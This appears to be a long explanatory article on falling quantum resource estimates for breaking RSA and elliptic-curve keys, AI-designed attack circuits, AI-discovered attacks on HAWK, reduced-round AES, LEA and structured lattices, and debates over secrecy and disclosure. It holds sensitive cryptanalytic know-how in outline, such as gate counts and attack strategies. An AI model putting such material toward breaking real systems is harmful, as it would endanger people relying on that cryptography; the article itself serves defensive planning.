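Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits needed by another factor of ten under the same assumptions. Other researchers soon did it by changing the assumptions. If qubits can interact with distant qubits as well as their neighbours, an error-correcting code can pack many logical qubits into one block. The Pinnacle architecture uses codes of this kind. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 120,820 physical qubits running for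 up to a month, still with microsecond error checks. Another 2026 estimate, listed in the references of *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), is 22,593 "cat qubits" running for 3.14 days. Cat qubits are a kind of superconducting qubit designed to suppress one type of error in the hardware itself.

### Elliptic curves take less work

A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as hard for an ordinary computer to break as a much longer RSA key, but a quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve key more easily. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, from Google and several other institutions, estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that breaking a 256-bit key would take fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They expect either version to need fewer than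 500,000 physical qubits on superconducting hardware and to finish in minutes. At one Toffoli gate every 10 microseconds, 70 million gates take just under 12 minutes. The paper is mainly about cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, but AI companies also rely on elliptic curves.

Google did not publish its circuits, but the French cryptographer André Schrottenloher, one of the three researchers behind the 2024 method for RSA, published his own in June. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) shows which steps use the gates. The attack is essentially a long series of additions, each combining two points on an elliptic curve to give another. It processes 512 bits of exponent 16 at a time, which would take 32 additions. A table lookup can replace the first, and extra work on an ordinary computer makes the last three unnecessary, leaving 28.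 In his smaller circuit, each addition uses about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, plus 200,000 for lookups, for a total of about 72 million gates on roughly 1,200 logical qubits. The same calculation for Google's smaller circuit gives 81 million gates.

These counts are for Bitcoin's curve, which uses a prime very close to a power of two, so the arithmetic needs fewer gates. For a curve over an arbitrary prime, Schrottenloher's smaller circuit needs about 106 million gates. Attacking other curves would therefore take up to 50% more gates, which is not enough to protect them.

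### The claim that 10,000 qubits are enough

A much smaller estimate appeared in the same month as Google's. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer in which each physical qubit is one atom held in a laser beam. The beams can bring any two atoms together, which allows very dense error-correcting codes. One of these codes stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 atoms, not counting the extra atoms that check for errors.

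Atoms are slow to move and to read. The paper assumes one round of error checks every millisecond, a thousand times slower than in Google's estimate, and a recent experiment that did not aim for speed took several milliseconds per round. The version with 11,961 atoms needs about 264 days to break one 256-bit elliptic-curve key and a physical error rate of 0.07 per cent, somewhat lower than the usual assumption of 0.1 per cent. At 5 milliseconds per round, it would take more than three and a half years. The version closest to the figure in the paper's title has 9,739 atoms and would take about 900 days by the paper's formula.

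The abstract also gives "just a few days" for 26,000 atoms, but the body of the paper gives 10 days. This version performs up to 130 Toffoli gates at once, using a technique for operating on many logical qubits in parallel. Researchers have so far simulated that technique for only about ten simultaneous measurements, and Cain and colleagues call the estimate preliminary. For RSA-2048, they estimate 97 days with 102,000 atoms. Their 13,255-atom machine could also break RSA-2048 in principle, but applying their formula to Gidney's circuit gives a runtime of about 27 years.

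| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Time per round of error checks | Time to break one key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 1 microsecond | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | 1 microsecond | Under a week |
| RSA-2048 | *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* | 120,820 | 1 microsecond | Up to a month |
| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues | 102,000 | 1 millisecond | 97 days |
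| 256-bit elliptic curve | Babbush and colleagues | Under 500,000 | 1 microsecond | Minutes |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Cain and colleagues | 26,000 | 1 millisecond | 10 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Cain and colleagues | 11,961 | 1 millisecond | 264 days |

The smallest machines in the table would therefore be practical against fewer kinds of targets than the largest. A machine that takes 264 days per key could attack a firmware-signing key that chips will trust for a decade, but it would be nearly useless against thousands of web connections, each with its own key.

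### Google's secret and how long it lasted

In 2025, Gidney found the main improvement behind Google's elliptic-curve estimate and wanted to publish it, as he had published earlier ones. According to his blog post *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), others objected that a published attack might help attackers more than defenders, because some companies, especially hardware makers, would not have replaced their cryptography in time if a code-breaking machine arrived within a few years. The compromise was to publish the size of the circuits with a proof that they existed, but keep the circuits secret. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, wrote that Google had consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to do the same.

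The proof was zero-knowledge, meaning that it convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. Google wrote a program that runs a given circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can do this because circuits of this type, given one definite input, behave almost like ordinary logic. The proof showed that somebody had run the program on some circuit and obtained the stated counts.

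Two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof that looked just as valid, for an impossible circuit with fewer qubits than Google's and no Toffoli gates at all. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the firm had found bugs in Google's program. An invalid operation code made the program perform a Toffoli gate but skip the line that counted it. Another bug let a gate use the same qubit as both input and output, which reset the qubit to 0, something no reversible quantum gate can do. The forged circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates. Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims. Until the fix, however, accepting the proof meant trusting Google's code as well as the mathematics.

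Schrottenloher's circuits appeared two months after Google's announcement. He had worked out the key ideas from the group's earlier papers. One of these, on a quantum optimisation algorithm, described a way to multiply numbers using fewer qubits, and multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of adding points on a curve. Gidney congratulated him and listed reasons why such secrets are hard to keep: announcing a secret draws many more people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists can be half the work of finding it, and a violent attacker learns whom to threaten. Gidney concluded that "we should just publish openly".

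This is a single case, and the secret was unusually hard to keep because the clue was already in print. A team that withheld every related technique could perhaps keep its secret for longer. But quantum programs for chemistry and optimisation use the same adders and multipliers, so the team would also have to stop publishing much of its harmless work. Secrecy would also bring little benefit, since nobody can run the attack yet and a two-month delay wouldn't help if the machine is years away. Google's numbers, which defenders need for planning, were public throughout, and Schrottenloher's open circuits have since made them easier to check.

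### Circuits designed by AI models

Finding a circuit that needs fewer qubits or gates is a good task for an AI model, because an ordinary program can quickly test and score each attempt. ECDSA.Fail is a public contest in which people and AI agents try to improve the same elliptic-curve addition circuit. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes one line of designs that went from 1,050 logical qubits to 825. The smallest circuit, however, needs about 489 million Toffoli gates for a single addition, some 180 times as many as Google's. Other entrants worked on reducing the gate count. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), for example, merges steps of the calculation to save both qubits and gates.

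In October 2026 Andi Gu and colleagues at Anthropic, Harvard and the quantum computing company QuEra reported a similar search, without the contest, in a preprint. According to The Vanguard USA, the researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 plain-language descriptions of eight quantum routines. Claude wrote each circuit as a Python program, and an evaluator checked it for correctness and scored it by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates. Claude then used the score to try again.

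The hardest step in adding two points is a division, which a computer carries out as a long series of small steps with a choice at each one. Quantum operations must be reversible, so earlier circuits stored a record of every choice to undo them later, and the record alone took about 500 qubits. In a 53-hour run, Claude found a way to work out the choices from the numbers themselves. People supplied only the initial brief and an occasional prompt to think more broadly. Claude then produced a range of designs that store some of the choices and recompute others. One uses 12 per cent more qubits than the smallest previous circuit but only one-seventeenth as many gates.

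The figure of 17 depends on which earlier circuit the new design is compared with. Circuits with very few qubits use enormous numbers of gates, so a design that greatly improves on one of them may still need more gates than circuits with more qubits. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that other earlier designs used fewer gates but substantially more qubits. If the baseline had been the 825-qubit circuit from the contest, the new design would have about 924 qubits and 29 million Toffoli gates per addition, while Google's smaller circuit has 1,175 qubits and only 2.7 million gates. With that many gates, Claude's design would be slow and useful mainly to someone very short of qubits.

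None of the eight circuits has run on quantum hardware, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The evaluator tested the circuits only on samples of inputs, so passing is good evidence that a circuit usually works but does not prove that it always does. The evaluator's score also leaves out how the qubits are connected and the overhead of error correction.

In November, Li, Wang and colleagues, a team from a Beijing company and Tsinghua University, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to rework Gidney's 2025 circuit for breaking RSA-2048 (*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, 2026). Gidney's circuit looks up a table entry separately for each of about 20,000 primes, and this loop takes nearly five hours of every run. In the new version, up to 24 primes share one lookup. The whole attack then takes 0.978 billion Toffoli gates, compared with 6.4 billion in Gidney's published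 design.

In addition to testing samples, the team calculated limits on the probability that some of their registers would overflow. These registers are so small that they could overflow about once in 10 billion cases, far too rarely for random tests to catch. The researchers also verified six of the circuits on every prime and published the code. They write that the model generated the main improvements and that they checked everything themselves.

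The record-setting circuit would not necessarily run on a smaller or cheaper machine. It uses 2,433 logical qubits, about 1,000 more than Gidney's, and Li and colleagues give no estimate in physical qubits. If the extra thousand all had to be active, they would add about 1.35 million physical qubits at Gidney's ratio of physical to active logical qubits. The number of supposedly easy operations for each Toffoli gate also rises, from about 13 in their smallest design to nearly 90. A more modest circuit in the same paper may be more useful to an early attacker. It has 1,359 logical qubits, slightly fewer than Gidney's, and 28 per cent fewer Toffoli gates.

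It is hard to tell how much of this progress depended on AI. Sharma and Lau's *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, from the same month, independently uses shared lookups for up to eight primes and reaches 2.55 billion gates. Human researchers also produced the much larger reductions in physical qubits between 2009 and 2025. The models' clearest contribution so far is speed. Claude found its new method of division in a little over two days. A model that can search this quickly also makes it harder to keep a circuit secret.

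AI could matter more if it helped people build the hardware. QuEra (2026) reported in August that Claude had written and tested the control logic for the lasers in one of its quantum computers. The system reportedly recovers in seconds, while an expert needs minutes, and holds the laser steadier than a specialist does by tuning it manually. The report is a company's account of its own product and covers one subsystem.

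### The machines of 2026

In March 2026 the most advanced quantum processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits, according to Cain and colleagues. Gidney's estimate requires 1,352 physical qubits for each logical qubit in active work, so none of those processors could hold even one. Google's estimate for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography calls for up to 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 5,000 times the 105 on its Willow chip.

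Atomic machines look closer. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, about half the number the 11,961-atom design needs, but they did not compute with them. Fault-tolerant computations on atoms have used up to about 500. Error rates in those experiments were about half the level at which error correction starts to help, and the researchers see a path to a tenth of that level. Another group has made an array of 360,000 laser traps, without atoms in them.

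Each of these results covers only part of the problem. A code-breaking machine would have to combine the atom count of one experiment with the accuracy of another, check for errors faster, and run for months while replacing lost atoms. Cain and colleagues consider the pieces compatible but say that combining them would take substantial engineering. All nine researchers are affiliated with Oratomic, a company that wants to build such machines by the end of the decade, as The Quantum Insider's *Oratomic Launches to Build Utility-scale Quantum Computers* (2026) reports.

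### Forecasts, targets and planning dates

Few of the dates people quote for a code-breaking quantum computer are forecasts. Google's 2029 is a deadline for moving its own systems to post-quantum cryptography. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a 2033 target for its programme to evaluate whether any proposed quantum computer can be worth more than it costs. A machine could pass that test by simulating molecules and still be too small to break a key. Oratomic's "end of the decade" is a company goal.

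The less risk a planner will accept, the larger the safety margin a planning date needs. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a code-breaking computer by 2030, 20 per cent by 2035 and 50 per cent by 2042. On these estimates, the machine is as likely as not to exist by 2042, but a company that will accept only a 5 per cent risk of being caught unprepared has to finish retiring vulnerable systems by 2030. Gidney made this reasoning explicit in his 2025 paper. He supported retiring vulnerable systems between 2030 and 2035, although he did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

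In a June 2026 blog post, Gidney said he thinks it possible but not likely that code-breaking machines could exist "within years". He means that the chance is above 10 per cent but not above 50, and he does not say how many years. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged in October 2026 that the chance within ten years was low. The two views may hardly differ, since many people would call a 15 per cent chance low. For Gidney, any chance above 10 per cent is enough to settle what a security team should do.

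The falling estimates are a reason to expect a code-breaking machine sooner, though by less than the ratios suggest. If the largest quantum computers doubled in size every year, a twentyfold cut in the number of qubits needed would bring the date forward by just over four years. A cut in Toffoli gates alone would shorten the attack without making the first capable machine any smaller. Hardware results would be better evidence about the date. A machine that ran error correction on several thousand atoms at once, with checks every millisecond, would remove much of the doubt about the 10,000-qubit designs. Failure to build one by the early 2030s would make Oratomic's goal look far too optimistic.

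## Whether the replacement ciphers hold, now that AI models attack them

Once a company has replaced RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum cryptography, the size of the first code-breaking quantum computer no longer matters to it, provided the replacements are secure. Foresight studies usually treat the move as the end of the danger, but in 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in ciphers of the same kind as the replacements. In July a model roughly halved the strength of a candidate for a future signature standard. In November another model found a quantum attack on the family of problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though the attack is useless at real key sizes. By early December nobody had published an attack that breaks ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

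### Equations with small errors

Both standards rely on the learning-with-errors problem (LWE), in which someone publishes a list of equations about a secret and makes most of them slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 5, and only the remainder after division by 17 counts.

| Sum | True remainder | Error | Published remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 7y | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| 11x + 4y | 2 | −1 | 1 |
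| 13x + 5y | 13 | 0 | 13 |

An attacker sees only the first and last columns. If there were no errors, school algebra on any two lines would give the secret. Because of the errors, the first two lines give x = 9 and y = 1, which can't be right because those values leave 3 instead of 13 in the third line. Here the attacker can try all 289 pairs and find that only 3 and 5 fit every line to within 1. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns and takes remainders after division by 3,329, which gives too many combinations for anyone to try, and ordinary elimination multiplies the errors until they hide the answer.

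The true remainders (7, 2, 13) are a lattice point and the published ones (8, 1, 13) are a nearby point, so this is another form of the nearest-point problem.

The same equations can carry a message. To send one bit to the secret's owner, a sender adds the first and third lines, which gives 15x + 12y and a remainder of 4. The sender transmits the 4 unchanged for a 0, or adds 8, about half of 17, and transmits 12 for a 1. The owner calculates that 15 × 3 + 12 × 5 leaves a remainder of 3 and subtracts it from the number received. A result near 0 means 0 and a result near 8 means 1, so the owner reads 1 as a 0 and 9 as a 1. At full size, an eavesdropper who does not know x and y cannot do the subtraction. ML-KEM uses a more efficient version of this method to agree on a key.

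### Structured and unstructured lattices

In the unstructured problem, 512 equations in 512 unknowns have 262,144 coefficients, each an independent random number. ML-KEM needs far fewer random numbers because it divides the table of coefficients into square blocks and derives each block from its first row. Every later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. In a block of side four, (2, 7, 1, 5) is followed by (−5, 2, 7, 1), then (−1, −5, 2, 7).

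Each block has n numbers along a side, where n is called the degree and is 256 in both standards. ML-KEM's table has k blocks along each side, where k is called the rank. With k = 2, the table has four blocks, and four rows of 256 numbers determine all 262,144 coefficients. Cryptographers call the problem Ring-LWE if there is one block and Module-LWE if there are several.

Even with this saving, lattice methods send much more data than elliptic curves. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 2,272 bytes for a key exchange with the middle version of ML-KEM and 64 bytes for a modern elliptic-curve exchange. FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured alternative, sends more than ten times as much as ML-KEM. The standards' designers accepted the risk that an attacker might one day exploit the repeated pattern.

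### A candidate signature scheme

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was against HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in NIST's search for additional standards. HAWK's public key is a scrambled description of a simple lattice, and an attacker who can undo the scrambling can forge signatures. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would help with this. A symmetry of a lattice moves its points but leaves the lattice as a whole unchanged, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. Claude found a suitable symmetry in HAWK's lattice, where earlier researchers had not settled whether one could be found efficiently.

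The expected work to break HAWK-256, a small version that serves as a test for attackers, fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The versions intended for real use remain impractical to attack. But the designers would have to double the size of the keys to restore their planned strength, and compactness was HAWK's main attraction.

The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for its models. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of Claude worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, another kept working on it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. The attack contains little new mathematics but combines known tools more thoroughly than human reviewers had, which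 suggests that other schemes with few reviewers may have similar weaknesses.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, but anyone can check this one by running the code to see whether it recovers a key. The company sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. Reports of what they did next conflict. On 29 July PostQuantum, a website about quantum security, wrote that the way forward was new parameters or a redesign. The security company Keyfactor later wrote that the team had withdrawn HAWK from the competition, and the newsletter Qtonic Quantum put the withdrawal 17 hours after the public disclosure. The later accounts agree, so HAWK has probably been withdrawn. The 17-hour gap is weak evidence of how fast cryptographers can react, since the team had already spent weeks with the attack.

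Before HAWK failed, researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop during the competition that produced ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Such competitions are meant to find flaws before anyone depends on a scheme, and AI helped do that with HAWK.

### Seven rounds of AES

The second July attack concerned AES-128, which scrambles its input in ten rounds of the same operation. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Earlier attacks on seven rounds work from both ends of the cipher towards the middle and look for matching values in an enormous precomputed table. At one stage, the best of them had to try 256 values of an unknown and look up each one. Claude devised a fingerprint of the data, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same whichever value is correct, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to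 compute, but Claude found further savings, and the complete attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, depending on how one measures the running time.

Nobody could carry out the attack, because the victim would first have to be persuaded to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under one key, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The attack also did not reach an eighth round, so the full cipher keeps its previous margin of three rounds.

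This discovery also cost about $100,000. Claude at first treated the task as hopeless and reported that "there's nothing easy to find". A researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for ideas worth publishing. It found the fingerprint within days and had the attack about a week after it started. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, and the team spent several hundred hours learning the field and preparing the paper. Because the attack is too big to run, confidence in it depends on people following the argument. Anthropic says that academics confirmed the findings, and expects checking to increasingly slow this kind of research.

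Claude made larger gains on ciphers that fewer people have studied. LEA, an international standard for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 of those rounds required 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Claude's attack uses fewer than 2³⁰ messages and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer, though Anthropic was still working out its exact limits in July. How hard people have tried to break a cipher is therefore better evidence of its safety than its age or its inclusion in a standard.

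### The lattice papers of November

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased Claude model. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time when the problem grows in a certain way. Quasi-polynomial time increases faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected quantum attacks on these problems to take.

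An algorithm can have this advantage and still be useless. For illustration, suppose an old method takes 2 to the power 0.3n steps and a new one takes 2 to the power 10(log₂ n)². These formulas do not describe the real attacks.

| Problem size n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2¹⁵⁴ | 2⁸¹⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2¹²²⁹ | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2²⁴⁵⁸ | 2¹⁶⁹⁰ |

The new method wins only at sizes where both are already hopeless.

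A designer can strengthen a Module-LWE scheme by enlarging the blocks or by adding more of them. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size n at 256 and add blocks, so ML-KEM's three versions have k = 2, 3 and 4 blocks. A theorem about ever larger blocks would not directly show how much security an extra block adds. The practical concern is that if the standards ever need strengthening, one of these two methods may add much less protection against quantum computers than the designers believed.

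The first outside assessment came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic had shown the findings to several of them in advance. CIRG found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the figure as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is probably a mix-up between qubits and operations, since a computer can use each qubit for many operations. *Anthropic's cryptography papers*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives a figure of billions of reliable qubits, which would still be far more than breaking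 RSA requires.

NIST intends the smallest version of ML-KEM to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which it estimates would take about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations on an ordinary computer. The new attack's exponent would have to shrink by about a factor of seven to reach 143, and making the attack a billion times faster would reduce the exponent by only 30. Even an attack that needed 2¹⁴³ operations would be impractical.

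CIRG nevertheless expects improvements soon. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* treats it as an open question whether they could ever make the actual standards easier to break. Anthropic tried to extend the attack to deployed schemes and failed. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that the company still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and calls the result "a limited signal" that people may find weaknesses there. The other three papers made Anthropic more confident in unstructured lattices. The work did not improve any attack on mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*.

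Anthropic also released a version of the main claims for Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. This makes a hidden logical error much less likely, provided that the statements given to Lean are the ones that matter. The check does not establish what the theorem means for security, a distinction Knodel (2026) also draws in *How to Respond*. The amount of computation needed to attack a real key is a separate calculation, and nobody can test it by experiment.

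### Earlier claims against lattices

Several people had already announced quantum attacks on lattices. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) discusses one in which reviewers quickly found a fatal flaw. In May 2026 Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University claimed to break every version of ML-KEM, along with HAWK and several other schemes. PostQuantum (2026) reports that his attack would take about 1,400 logical qubits and 100 million gates. Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 needs roughly the same number of logical qubits, so if Luo were right, ML-KEM would be hardly any safer than RSA. Cryptographers do not appear to have accepted the claim. Six months later, CIRG's assessment still treated all known attacks on ML-KEM as impractical, and one of the reviewers who spoke to NPR called Anthropic's far weaker result a surprise.

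Daniel Simon's claim got more attention because one of his algorithms from the 1990s had helped inspire Shor's. At the end of July he posted a draft claiming that a quantum computer could solve the dihedral coset problem quickly. The computer receives many samples, each combining two numbers a fixed distance apart, and has to find that distance. The starting point changes at random from one sample to the next, so the samples cannot simply be compared. Researchers had long known that a fast and sufficiently robust solution would also solve important lattice problems.

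About two weeks later Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that Simon's approach could not give an efficient algorithm. They knew of no repair that would get around their theorem, but did not claim that none exists. Simon replied in a note on 7 October and posted a revised paper the next day. PostQuantum reported on 11 October that the theorem still stands and that neither paper contains a practical attack on ML-KEM.

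These failures are a reason to doubt the next announcement, but only weak evidence that lattices are safe. They show that experts keep looking for quantum attacks and that the community catches mistakes quickly. Anthropic's November result differs from them because it is much more modest, outside cryptographers saw it before publication, and its main claims came with a machine-checked proof.

### What the confidence rests on

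In June an advocate of using ML-KEM alone, without an elliptic-curve exchange, argued that the risk was not severe because no known attack exploiting the structure of Module-LWE beat general lattice attacks at the standard sizes. The advocate added that Module-LWE, unlike RSA and elliptic curves, has a worst-case-to-average-case reduction. This is a proof that anyone who could solve random instances of the problem could also solve the hardest instances of a related lattice problem.

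In *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein quotes this argument and objects to it under the subtitle "Many differences between marketing and reality". The topics he lists include asymptotics and looseness. An asymptotic proof describes what happens as problems grow without limit. A loose proof loses so much efficiency in converting one problem into another that it may guarantee nothing for a key of 512 or 1,024 unknowns.

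The November paper strengthens Bernstein's side, though not decisively. The advocate's first point is still literally true, because the new attack is slower than general methods at the standard sizes. But the structure helps an attacker in a way that surprised experts. Anyone who draws confidence from an asymptotic proof should also let an asymptotic attack reduce that confidence. The strongest evidence for ML-KEM is that years of direct attacks have failed at the sizes people use, and the November paper doesn't change that.

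Programming mistakes may be a more immediate problem. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) examines past failures in software for Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, and warns that programmers are writing new code faster than ever and that much of it has bugs. An attacker who finds such a bug does not need to solve any lattice problem. Anthropic's models found implementation errors in several major cryptographic libraries before they found flaws in the algorithms.

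### Whether AI is the nearer threat

An attack that runs on ordinary computers could be used the day someone discovers it. The quantum method of attack is already known, but nobody has built a machine that can carry it out, so defenders can track progress in the hardware. They have no similar way to measure how close an AI model is to discovering a new attack. The July searches were also cheap enough for many governments and companies to repeat. Anthropic says that a year earlier its models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

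AI models threaten public-key methods more than AES. AES deliberately mixes data in a messy way that leaves little structure for a shortcut to exploit, whereas public-key methods need a neat mathematical structure. People have found only a handful of suitable mathematical problems, and relatively few specialists study them, so AI models, which can search tirelessly, have a better chance of finding a weakness there. AI models are also designing smaller quantum circuits for attacking elliptic curves, which links the AI threat to the quantum one.

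No published attack has broken a deployed standard. HAWK was only a candidate, the AES attack covers seven of ten rounds, and the lattice attack needs a computer that cannot be built. However, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that two days after the lattice papers appeared, three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies (the National Security Agency, or NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director) added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

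The agencies did not name the systems. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods and to remove several unapproved kinds of encryption, some of them widely used on websites. That would be odd advice if the problem were in ML-KEM, so the weakness probably affects older or less common methods. It could range from a minor loss of strength in a popular algorithm to a complete break of an obscure one.

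AI is therefore more likely than quantum computing to produce a surprise in the next few years, particularly for ciphers that few people have examined. The quantum threat to RSA and elliptic curves is still better established, because Shor's algorithm is known to work and no comparable method for ordinary computers is public. The two threats mostly call for the same response. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, moved its plan for post-quantum website certificates from 2029 to 2027, citing AI and the NSA's advice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. When it changed the plan, 73 per cent of people's browser connections through Cloudflare already used post-quantum encryption, but only 18 per cent of the servers behind those websites supported it.

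### Hybrids and crypto-agility

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the methods it replaces. It advises organisations to choose the highest security level that each application can support. It also recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics.

In a hybrid key exchange, the two computers run both an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM, then mix the two secrets into one key, so an attacker has to break both exchanges to recover the key. By Patton and Schwabe's figures, the elliptic-curve part adds less than 3 per cent to the data that ML-KEM sends. For signatures, the sender signs twice and the recipient accepts the message only if both signatures are valid. This also limits the damage from a bug in new ML-DSA software.

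Combining elliptic curves with ML-KEM protects against a flaw in lattices that ordinary computers can exploit. A code-breaking quantum computer would defeat the elliptic curves, leaving only ML-KEM, which relies on lattices. Protecting against both such a computer and a failure of lattices requires two post-quantum methods of different kinds. For signatures, SLH-DSA can serve as the second, because it relies on hash functions instead of lattices. For key establishment, NIST in 2025 selected HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes. CIRG wants NIST to prioritize further alternatives of this kind, even if they are somewhat less efficient. Some uses of lattices have no good substitute yet. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, said after the November papers that systems for computing on encrypted data desperately need an alternative, "at least as a backup".

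Crypto-agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it, would shorten the dangerous period after a break. It is hard to achieve because many applications and devices contain their own copy of the cryptographic software, and someone has to update each one. In MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler suggests judging an organisation by how quickly it can respond when the recommended algorithms change. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change key establishment in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to change signatures. An agency that hard-codes ML-KEM to meet the first deadline might have to repeat the whole migration if ML-KEM were broken. Agility cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded, though a hybrid can if it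 was in use when they were recorded.

### How Anthropic disclosed the results

For HAWK, Anthropic followed the usual practice for disclosing security flaws. It told the designers first, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, and notified NIST's public mailing list on the day it published. The November disclosure went less smoothly. Anthropic shared its findings privately with several cryptographers on 16 November. By 26 November the journal *Nature* was asking whether AI had broken internet encryption. The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of a coming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis", but said it would not endanger deployed systems. On Sunday 29 November Steve Weis, an Anthropic security engineer, posted a link to CIRG's new website without saying what the group was for. He later explained that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and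 that his post was not an announcement, but by then people were speculating that RSA had been broken.

The papers came out on Monday night. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the result a "nothingburger" that had scared people for no reason. But Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because only such attempts can justify trusting it.

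Kobeissi's complaint is fair. Two weeks of private review were reasonable, since reviewers needed time to check whether the attack could work on real keys. But once Anthropic knew that it could not, a short statement that no deployed system was at risk would have prevented most of the alarm without helping attackers. Mumtaz's dismissal goes too far, because a result can be harmless today and still change which mathematics people should rely on in 20 years.

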